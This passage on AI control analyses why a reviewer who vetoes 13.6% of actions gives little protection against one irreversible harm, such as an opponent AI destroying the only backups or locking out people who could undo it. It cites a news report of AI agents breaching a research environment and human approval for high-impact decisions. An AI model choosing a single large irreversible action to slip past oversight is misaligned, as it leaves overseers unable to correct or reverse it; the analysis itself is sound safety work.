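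The calculation is not reassuring if the opponent needs only one action, such as destroying the only backups or locking out everyone who could undo it. With a 13.6% chance of a veto, that action runs about 86% of the time, and discovering the opponent afterwards does not reverse the damage. A reviewer who could catch the opponent over a long series of small harms may therefore give almost no protection against one large harm, and an opponent that fears exposure has a reason to prefer the large one.

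OpenAI seems to draw a similar distinction in its security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, some detections trigger limited automated responses, but people make the high-impact decisions. Requiring a person's approval for those decisions would keep harmful actions from going through when no one is available to review them, but a careless reviewer could still approve one.
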